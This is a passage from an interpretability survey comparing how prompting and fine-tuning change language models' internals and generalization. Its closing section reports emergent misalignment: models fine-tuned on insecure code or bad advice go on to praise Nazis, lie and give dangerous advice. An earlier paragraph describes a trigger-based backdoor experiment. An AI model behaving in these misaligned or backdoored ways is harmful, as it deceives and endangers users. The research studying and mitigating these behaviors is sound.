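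How much of a circuit survives may also depend on the training method. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The model's circuit contained about 52% of the original circuit's heads after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 68% after reinforcement learning.

Chance alone would produce most of this overlap, because the original circuit had 297 heads, more than half of the model's total. A random set as large as the supervised model's circuit would contain 46% of the original heads, and one as large as the reinforcement-learning circuit would contain 51%. The supervised result is therefore only about six points above chance, and the reinforcement-learning result about 17. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so it apparently restored heads that supervised training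 had displaced, unless the circuit search simply varies from run to run. The experiment suggests caution about treating all fine-tuning alike, but it covers only one model and one task, so it can't establish how much of a circuit either method usually preserves.

### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

Some fine-tuning has an even simpler effect than improving or rewiring a circuit. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model draws conclusions that are not stated in its fine-tuning data. In one task, the model trains on inputs and outputs of a function such as $3x+2$, identified only by a random six-letter name, and can afterwards describe the function in words or code. In another, the model trains on choosing risky options and afterwards describes itself as a risk-taker.

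They trained LoRA corrections on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B. In most tasks, a correction to a single well-chosen layer worked at least as well as corrections to all layers. For an input $z$ to the MLP's final weight matrix, LoRA adds the vector $BAz$ to the output. The correction had rank 64, so $BAz$ could have pointed in very different directions for different tokens. The researchers recorded it for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all these vectors lay along one line, so that

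$$BAz \approx c(z)\,v$$

Here $v$ is a fixed direction and $c(z)$ is a number that can vary with the token. To test whether this variation mattered, they replaced the correction with a constant multiple of $v$. For the function $3x+2$, the constant vector reproduced much of the effect in early layers but was less reliable than LoRA. Constant vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on every task except one involving a backdoor, where both failed the final test.

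The backdoor task required the model to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding a constant vector worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes the last token's query so that attention heads pick up the trigger if it is present, which would explain why the same vector has different effects on different prompts. The researchers were testing whether the model would report that it had a backdoor, but neither LoRA nor the vector taught it to do so.

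Gupta and colleagues found a similar shortcut for cue-following. They took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at one early layer and added this vector to the base model. The base model then followed cues on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. It also got many more questions wrong without a cue, so the vector didn't reproduce all of the fine-tuned model's behavior.

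Prompting and fine-tuning can both work, to some extent, by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream in the early or middle layers, which later layers then use to produce the behavior. In the case of prompting, this is a function vector. This is what one would expect if both select an ability the model already has.

The shared form doesn't show that the two vectors are the same, or even that they trigger the same computation. Adding a vector can change a model's behavior in many ways. For example, a vector that makes a model write antonyms could activate a stored notion of opposites or raise the probability of certain words. The vectors also come from different places. Attention heads compute a function vector from the prompt, whereas in these experiments fine-tuning changed an MLP or trained the vector directly.

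Comparing the directions of the two vectors wouldn't settle the question either. When Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function five times from different random starting points, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the real function and for its code name. As with function vectors from different prompt formats, low similarity would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A more informative test would add each vector to the original model and check whether ablating the same later components blocks the effects of both.

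### Function vectors after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one task can also weaken a model's ability to learn other tasks from a prompt. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models on sequences of new tasks, then tested them on four general tasks with and without examples in the prompt. They assume, following Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, that a model infers a task from the prompt and then carries it out.

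Jiang and colleagues argue that when a model fails at a task after fine-tuning, it is mainly because the prompt no longer leads it to the right task, rather than because it can no longer carry out the task. As accuracy on a task fell, the task's function vector generally became less similar to the original, and the similarity rose again when accuracy recovered.

Adding a general task's original function vector to the fine-tuned models raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by an average of 7.3 points in one setting. A function vector can also help a model that has forgotten nothing, so this gain alone isn't strong evidence that the vector restored what fine-tuning had disrupted. Subtracting the newly trained task's vector gave more convincing evidence. In one case, it raised HellaSwag accuracy from 39.5% to 49.1%, which suggests that the new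 task had been interfering with an ability that was still there. But recovery was only partial, so some of the old ability may have been lost.

Fine-tuning damaged learning from examples most. After Llama2-7b-chat was fine-tuned on a sequence of classification tasks, its average score without examples fell from 42.2 to 37.7. With five examples in the prompt, it fell from 46.6 to 27.0, so adding examples now lowered the score. The loss was larger with examples than without them in all 12 combinations of four models and three task sequences in the main results. Lee and colleagues' theory of a single attention layer predicts this kind of damage when fine-tuning changes all the weights and uses no examples in the prompt.

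The researchers added a penalty for changing the function-vector heads' outputs and a second term that encouraged the model to behave as it would with the task's original function vector. In Llama2-7b-chat, this raised scores on prompts with examples by an average of 17.5 points over existing training methods. Because they added both terms, it's unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the heads stable.

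Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, avoid much of the damage by giving the model extra room. They copy the first weight matrix of an MLP, which doubles the number of its internal units, and halve the weights that lead out of each copy. If $Y$ is the output of the original units and $W$ the matrix that follows, then

$$\begin{pmatrix}Y & Y\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 W\\ \tfrac12 W\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12 YW + \tfrac12 YW = YW$$

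The enlarged model therefore starts out identical to the original. In the main version of the method, fine-tuning changes only the new copies. Trained this way, Gemma3-1B learned new tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept nearly all its accuracy on a test of common sense. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another) reduced that accuracy almost to zero.

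The new method also preserved the function vectors better than ordinary fine-tuning did. After training on entailment, it kept five of the original top ten heads, and the function vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original. Ordinary fine-tuning kept two heads, with a similarity of 0.28. For translation, the new method kept five heads, with a similarity of 0.76, while ordinary fine-tuning kept three, with a similarity of 0.58.

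Adila and colleagues never changed the attention weights in these two tests, yet other heads replaced half of the top ten. The altered MLPs must have affected what the heads received or how much their outputs mattered. A different list of top heads after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that training rebuilt the heads. The vector for entailment still stayed almost the same, perhaps because the five heads that remained in the top ten supplied most of it.

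Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples can also improve a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained only the query and key matrices, rewarding induction heads for attending to the right labels in the prompt and penalizing attention to wrong ones. With 512 training prompts per dataset, Llama3-8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks rose from 66.6% to 80.2%. Their analysis suggests that ordinary training on prompts with examples changes attention in a similar way. But the improvement was partly specific to the training dataset. In a version of the model with compressed weights, accuracy on other datasets fell slightly, though less than it did after ordinary training on the same prompts.

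### Separate routes for examples and instructions

Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions. To examine whether it builds on the heads that learn from examples, Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from instructions. Todd and colleagues had found the relevant heads by shuffling the answers in a list of examples, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson's group replaced each instruction with text of similar length and probability that gave no useful information about the task. The replacement could be random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. For antonyms, for example, "Provide the plural version" could replace "Create an opposing term".

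The researchers otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure, using the top 20 heads. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 simple tasks, on prompts with no instruction or examples. Instructions therefore also produce a vector that can trigger a task.

Only four to seven of these heads in the main models were also among the top 20 for examples. By contrast, when Opiełka and colleagues changed only the format of a question, the same heads wrote different vectors. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

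Davidson and colleagues also report that vectors built from the instruction heads' outputs on examples mostly worked better than vectors built from the example heads' outputs on instructions. They suggest that learning from examples is more basic to language models, and that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's probability, in percentage points, from replacing a single head's output.

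| Model | Examples: example heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

As the researchers argue, instruction heads have a larger absolute effect on prompts with examples than example heads have on prompts with instructions. The comparison reverses if one measures each effect relative to that of the best heads for the same kind of prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, instruction heads have 21% of the effect of example heads on prompts with examples, while example heads have 50% of the effect of instruction heads on prompts with instructions. The reversal holds in all four models, so the evidence for an asymmetry depends on the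 measure and is weaker than the evidence for partial overlap.

Davidson's group compared base and post-trained models to see where the instruction route comes from. Post-training didn't change the number of shared heads or the similarity between their outputs for examples and for instructions. The researchers infer that post-training leaves the example heads unchanged and adds another way to work out a task from instructions. The table supports the second part more clearly than the first, because the instruction heads' effect at least doubled in both models, while the example heads' effect barely changed in the larger model but nearly doubled in the smaller one.

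The OLMo-2 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training, show when the change happens. Instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but the final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. The base model could already follow the instructions. With the five best instructions for each task, it averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 84% for the final model, so post-training did little to improve performance on these simple tasks. It may have concentrated an existing ability in fewer heads, or made its effect easier to reproduce with a single vector, instead of creating a new mechanism.

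The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. The tasks were simple, the models had at most eight billion weights, and the researchers ran each setting only once. They added vectors at a fixed depth in the main experiments, although choosing the best layer for each model gave broadly similar results. They also extracted task representations in only one way, so examples and instructions might still share a representation that function vectors don't capture.

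Davidson and colleagues tested more directly what post-training adds by inserting instruction vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose substantially in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2, nearly to the level the vectors achieved in the post-trained models. The later layers of these base models could evidently already use the vectors, so post-training must have changed mainly how the models produce them. In the two smaller Llama-3.2 models, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

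## The same task taught by prompt and by fine-tuning

The most direct way to test whether prompting and fine-tuning use the same machinery is to teach one model a task both ways, from the same examples where possible, and compare the results. Most such studies find that a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy differ in their middle layers, and often in how they generalize. One early study reported that the two reach nearly the same internal state, but its evidence comes mainly from the last layer.

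### Sorting pairs of numbers

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made one of the most closely matched comparisons in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They taught Llama-3-8B to label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 as "Baz" or "Rud". If each pair is plotted as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and its angle sets the rule. At 0° or 90° only one number matters, while at 45° the label depends on which number is larger.

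Both versions of the model received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label. For each number of examples, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model. They then tested both versions on all 10,000 possible pairs.

The prompted and fine-tuned models improved at a similar speed and reached similar accuracy, but the fine-tuned model was more confident and the two made different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. It also drew the boundary too close to 45°, as if the task were to say which number is larger, so the boundary was too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°. The fine-tuned model also did better at 0°, 45° and 90° than at other angles, but its bias toward 45° was weaker. Confavreux and colleagues think these biases come from pretraining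 and that fine-tuning may weaken them.

The prompted model's tendency to extend labels to similar inputs has a parallel in ordinary text. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared prompted language models with simple classifiers trained on the same examples. On average, the language models behaved more like a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than like a logistic regression trained by gradient descent. Neither classifier is a fine-tuned language model, so the comparison provides little evidence about fine-tuning.

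The order of the examples also affected the prompted model. When the two labels strictly alternated, it ignored the numbers and gave every pair it was tested on the next label in the pattern, even if the prompt had shown that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. The fine-tuned model is given only one pair when it answers, so it has no pattern of labels to continue.

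To compare the models internally, the researchers recorded the last token's state at every layer for each of the 10,000 pairs, then measured the cosine similarity between different pairs' states within each model. The early layers looked much the same in both models. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's states had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. The prompted model kept distinct states for different pairs in every layer. Pairs in its prompt also had unusually similar states, whatever their label.

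The researchers ran two controls to test whether the collapse depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA weakened it, but the states still looked much more like those from ordinary fine-tuning than those from prompting. Freezing the unembedding matrix, which turns the final state into probabilities for each token, didn't remove the collapse either. The collapse developed as accuracy improved and seemed to keep growing after accuracy leveled off. The researchers found the same contrast between prompting and fine-tuning in Qwen3-8B, where LoRA again weakened the collapse.

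Because this method compares states within one model, it isn't misled if fine-tuning merely rotates the model's internal coordinates. But it can't show whether the fine-tuned model has lost the details of its input or has only added a stronger signal for the label. Suppose each state has a part of length 1 that is specific to the pair, and a part of length $k$ that points one way for "Baz" and the other way for "Rud", with all these parts otherwise at right angles. The cosine between two pairs with the same label is then

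$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

This is 0.2 when $k$ is 0.5 and 0.9 when $k$ is 3. Two models could therefore represent the task in the same way, yet one could appear to have collapsed because its label signal was stronger. A stronger signal could also explain why the fine-tuned model was more confident.

Confavreux and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking the internal differences to the different mistakes is only correlational, and they call for causal experiments. One such experiment would patch the fine-tuned model's label signal into the base model.

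### Training a model to match its prompted activations

*IA2* found a similar pattern in the outputs of attention layers. It compared prompted and fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with one to four billion weights, using the same examples for both. The outputs were more alike in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

They then tried to make fine-tuning reproduce what prompting does. For each training example, they put the remaining examples in the prompt and recorded the attention outputs while the model answered. Next they removed the examples from the prompt and trained the weights until the model produced similar attention outputs without them. If $A^i$ is the model's attention output for example $i$ and $A^i_{\text{ICL}}$ is the recorded one, training minimizes the squared distance between them:

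$$\sum_i \lVert A^i - A^i_{\text{ICL}} \rVert^2$$

After this step they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers as usual. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples. The "matched" model went through only the first step.

| Task | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Matched | Matched, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
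| Multiple-choice science | 87.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| True-or-false reasoning | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Grade-school math | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 55.3% |

The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks, but beat prompting on only two. It also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On SST2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 for the prompted model, 0.22 for the fine-tuned one and 0.06 after both steps. Matching alone gave a gap of 0.28, so the good calibration on this task came from combining the two steps.

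Four examples are very few for fine-tuning. On SST2, where guessing is right about half the time, the fine-tuned model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across five runs. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over to larger training sets. The result still shows that changed weights can partly reproduce the activations a prompt causes. Fine-tuning normally rewards only the right answer, and some of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning must come from that.

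Matching activations isn't always necessary. The researchers also trained models on the full output probabilities of the prompted model. On grade-school math with a small Llama model, this reached 36.1% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.0% for training on activations and answers together. On SST2 with eight examples, it reached 55.9%, compared with 66.9% for the combined method. For longer answers, imitating the prompted model's outputs may therefore give most of the benefit of the combined method.

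*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) describes training models to behave without a prompt as they had behaved with it. It reports that performance gains from this training don't necessarily mean that the model has internalized task-specific knowledge from the prompt. Generic instructions, such as one to be decisive, made the prompted model less uncertain about its next words, and this may account for much of the improvement.

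*IA2* also compares the weight changes themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights in directions almost at right angles to those used in activation matching, while models that were matched and then fine-tuned shared about 39% of their directions with matched models. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning practically can't reach the weights that matching finds. Two random sets of eight directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions would overlap by only 8/2,500, or 0.3%, so almost any two unrelated changes would look nearly perpendicular. Some overlap was also likely in the models trained with both steps, because their fine-tuning started from matched weights.

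A more recent method, *Cortex* (2026), extends matching to the whole hidden state after each layer's MLP. It uses both these states and the model's outputs to write a prompt's contents into the weights.

### Earlier comparisons

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama and Mistral models arrange questions internally. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and looked for clusters among the last token's states. With five examples in the prompt, the early layers grouped questions by subject. In Llama-3-8B, the agreement between clusters and subjects (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match) rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. Fine-tuning mixed the subjects more in the early layers but produced clearer clusters in the later ones, grouped by the letter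 of the answer. The change between grouping by subject and grouping by answer came around layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3-8B.

This agrees with the number task, where fine-tuning also organized the states around the answer. But the last-token states may have clustered by subject simply because prompts about the same subject shared most of their text. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so those prompts probably contained the same five examples. The fine-tuning data was also larger, since the researchers had added questions until accuracy was comparable.

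In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) compared components instead of states. Their tasks contained a hidden shortcut. In (6 − 1) + (6 − 6) × (−10 + 1 + 2 + 13), for example, the second bracket is zero, so a model can ignore the third. They disrupted each attention head in GPT-Neo-1.3B to see how much the output changed, then listed the six most important heads before and after learning. Fine-tuning replaced one of the six, while a prompt with 32 examples replaced five. They call this change in heads a circuit shift and suggest it explains why prompting was better at finding the shortcut.

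The comparison doesn't establish that prompting changes a model's method more than fine-tuning does. The researchers fine-tuned with only one pass through 1,600 examples, at a low learning rate. On the same kind of arithmetic, fine-tuning did far better than prompting in four of their seven models, but they don't report a circuit comparison for those four. Prakash and colleagues also found, in their study of entity tracking, that a fine-tuned model can improve at a task while the original heads keep the same roles, so a nearly unchanged list of top heads doesn't mean the model learned little.

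Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, reached the opposite conclusion, that in-context learning is "implicit" instruction tuning. They took an instruction and a single example of sentiment analysis, and either put both in LLaMA-2-7B's prompt or used LoRA to fine-tune the model on them. They then compared the last token's state in the last layer in both cases with its state in the original model given only the instruction. The prompted and fine-tuned states had a similarity of about 0.9 with each other and almost none with the original.

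### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of layer. A model computes its next word directly from the last token's final state, so two models about to answer "positive" are likely to have similar final states, however they reached that answer. Duan and colleagues examined every layer and found high similarity at the bottom and top but low similarity in the middle. *IA2* later reported the same pattern. Function vectors have most of their effect in the middle layers, so those layers are a better place to look for differences in how a model represents a rule.

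The prompted and fine-tuned states also need to be compared with the original state, because they can be similar either when both have moved in the same direction or when neither has moved. When Duan and colleagues used a translation example and then asked about sentiment, the two states were again very similar, but both were also close to the original. The same was true of sentiment examples in the larger LLaMA-2-13B. High similarity in these cases shows only that the example made little difference. Similarity is more informative in the main experiment, where both states had moved far from the original, but even there it fell considerably when the researchers left out the instruction during fine-tuning.

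An obvious remedy is to compare the changes instead of the states themselves, but this can go wrong as well. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the similarities that Dai and colleagues had reported as evidence for implicit fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the original output. Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1, and prompting and fine-tuning add changes $r$ and $r'$, each of length $\sqrt{3}$ and at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The two changes have nothing in common. But both new outputs have length 2, so scaling turns the changes into

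$$\frac{z+r}{2} - z = \frac{r-z}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z+r'}{2} - z = \frac{r'-z}{2}$$

Both now contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity on six datasets fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also measured the similarity in a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples. This model scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. The trained model scored higher on a measure of changes in attention patterns, but on only three of the five datasets. A similarity score is therefore evidence of shared learning only if it exceeds an untrained model's score.

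Deutch and colleagues suggest that the middle layers might differ between prompting and fine-tuning because examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers below it. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer according to errors at the output, so the layers above it also influence the change. When the researchers trained each layer separately on its own prediction of the next word, the average similarity to prompting rose from 0.10 to 0.17. That is still low, so this difference can explain only part of the gap.

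The extra text in a prompt also complicates the comparison. The last token divides its attention among all the tokens before it, so adding examples changes its attention output even if they teach the model nothing. This could make prompting and fine-tuning look less alike than they are. Examples can also make the two methods look more alike than they are, because both examples and fine-tuning teach the answer format as well as the rule.

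Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a way to separate these effects on performance. They measure how many bits a prompt or fine-tuning saves when the model predicts an answer, where one bit corresponds to doubling the answer's probability. They prove that the expected saving has three parts:

$$\text{saving} = \text{information about the answer} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

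Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations about what answers look like. A prompt can help in this way even if it contains no information about the particular answer. Decoding loss is the stored information that the model fails to use.

For example, suppose half of a set of reviews are positive and half are negative. Without examples, the model gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of 0.05 each, because the prompt doesn't show that the answer should be one of these words. Examples that show only the format could raise both to 0.5, which saves $\log_2(0.5/0.05)$, or about 3.3 bits per review. Identifying the sentiment perfectly would save one more bit. Most of the improvement from prompting would then be unrelated to the rule, and the same could be true of most of the changes in the model's activations.

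Yin and colleagues controlled for extra text by testing a prompt with many arithmetic examples but no hidden shortcut. With this prompt, two of the six most important heads were replaced, compared with five when the shortcut was present, so some of the apparent circuit shift came from having examples at all. A further control could use the same examples with shuffled labels, both in a prompt and to fine-tune another copy of the model, to measure what the correct labels add in each case. The difference in the middle layers is well supported, but without such a control it is unclear how much of it concerns the rule.

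### Reversals and syllogisms

Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in what a model can infer from the facts it has learned. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts by each method and tested it on what followed from those facts. For prompting, they put the whole training set in the context, or an eighth of the documents if the dataset was one of the largest.

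The clearest difference came from the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". The training data described some fictional celebrities only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and four names to choose from. With the training set in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored below chance because the training set also described other celebrities in both orders, and the model always preferred names it had learned to produce after a description.

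A plausible explanation is that a prompted model has both the name and the description in its context, so attention can link them in either direction. Fine-tuning on the forward sentence mainly trains the model to predict the description from the name, and gives it little training in the reverse.

Prompting had a smaller advantage on reversed comparisons between nonsense words, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. For syllogisms, the model had to combine statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" into "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, perhaps because word associations are enough for some of the simpler forms, but prompting did much better.

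The researchers also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real names with nonsense words. Prompting worked moderately better overall. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals, possibly because related facts offered another way to reach the answer. Both methods had difficulty when the training data gave only one fact about a category.

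Another exception was the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, where fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms. Prompting also became much less accurate on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. They tested only these two Gemini models, though other researchers had already documented the reversal curse in several models.

Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to draw conclusions by linking each document to the rest of the training set. When they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrity test and often better on the other tests. The weights can evidently store the reversed facts and conclusions, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably derive them,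 so a prompted model has to generate them first.

A follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), reports that this kind of added data failed completely on new bodies of knowledge. Training a model to reason in writing before it answers worked better on both familiar and new knowledge. It also helped with strict reversals, where the training documents contain no intermediate steps. Prompting was still the most accurate method for those.

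### What generalization says about the algorithm

If a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy used the same algorithm to get from examples to answers, they should draw the same conclusions from the same data. A difference in strength could make one fail more often, but it would not easily explain why one gets nearly every reversal right and the other almost none. This gap is evidence against a single shared algorithm for learning and using these facts.

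Differences in behavior between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one don't rule out shared parts. Both might use the same later layers to answer a question once the relevant fact is available, but differ in whether they can retrieve it. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting fine-tuning documents into separate sentences improved generalization when the training data included added inferences, but sometimes made it worse when the data didn't. A difference between one prompt and one fine-tuning run may therefore partly reflect how the researchers arranged the data.

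Similar generalization is weaker evidence of shared machinery, because different algorithms can give the same answers on any limited test, as Sun and Toneva's transformers did. Two models can also perform similarly because both fail. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compared the two methods in 18 models with up to 13 billion weights, and both problems could affect its results.

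The models learned artificial languages in which a grammar turns abstract symbols, step by step, into strings of digits or letters. The researchers tested whether a model gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one token added, removed or replaced. This test compares prompting and fine-tuning more fairly than the probabilities alone, which can differ between the two methods for reasons unrelated to the grammar. A score of 0.5 means the model is guessing, and 1 means it perfectly separates correct strings from altered ones.

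Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when trained on enough examples. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting with the same number of examples, though prompting came close in a few models.

The researchers then changed between one and five rules of the grammar without teaching the models the new version. Prompting and fine-tuning now did about equally well, but both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. This could happen if the prompted and fine-tuned models had learned the same thing, or if they had learned different methods that both depended on the original grammar. The result may not extend to natural language. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the same researchers found that fine-tuning generalized better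 than prompting to new kinds of text.

A finer comparison suggests that the two methods diverge. The researchers measured how improbable each test string was for the prompted model and for the fine-tuned one. These measurements were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to fall as the models saw more examples and learned the language better. The early agreement may come largely from the shared base model, which already assigns some strings higher probability than others. The later decline is consistent with prompting and fine-tuning learning the grammar in different ways. But correlations can also fall because the remaining strings differ less in difficulty, and the study measured only outputs, not the steps that produced them.

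The methods also responded differently to the choice of tokens. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced its symbols with tokens that were rare in pretraining, prompting worked much less well, while fine-tuning worked about as well as before. This matches the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw when they gave celebrities nonsense names. Prompting relies on the representations learned in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model represents and uses an unfamiliar token. The two methods may therefore share more machinery when a task uses familiar words and concepts than when it uses unfamiliar symbols.

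## Misalignment from narrow examples, in the prompt and in training

Bad examples on one subject can make a model behave badly on others, whether the examples are in its fine-tuning data or in its prompt. If prompting and fine-tuning share more machinery for familiar concepts than for unfamiliar symbols, this behavior is a good place to look for shared machinery, because pretraining data contains many villains. Researchers have found directions in activation space that largely control the behavior when fine-tuning causes it, but they have hardly studied what happens inside models when a prompt causes it.

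### Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Training on the same answers didn't have this effect in the original tests when the users in the data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

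The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley's group had fixed in advance. Most later studies use the same scoring, in which a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

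Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the safety-trained version, so it can't come only from undoing that training.

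### One direction for many fine-tuned models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. They then averaged its activations $h$ over misaligned and aligned answers and took the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

Adding $v$ to a middle layer of the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. To ablate the direction, they subtracted from each activation its component along $v$:

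$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

In a small LoRA version of the medical model, this cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Using the same vector in a separate model fine-tuned on reckless sports recommendations cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

The match between the models has limits. When the researchers used the smallest possible LoRA correction, which can only add multiples of one vector, the vector it learned had a cosine of 0.04 with $v$. But the two vectors changed later layers in similar ways, with a cosine of 0.42, so this is another case where vectors that look unrelated have partly the same effect.

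Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain why fine-tuning produces this general solution. A model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject if training also penalizes it for drifting from the original model's outputs. But the general solution achieves a lower loss and is more robust to disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

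Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning on bad data increased their activity, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. They found ten that could misalign the original GPT-4o and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

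They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so the feature reflects something the model already represented. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. These characters also behave badly on other subjects, so the model does too.

### Doubts about a universal direction

Nadaf's experiments give more direct evidence that the relevant directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning. He had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. He reduced these differences to a four-dimensional subspace in each of four unrelated domains. The four subspaces overlapped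 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

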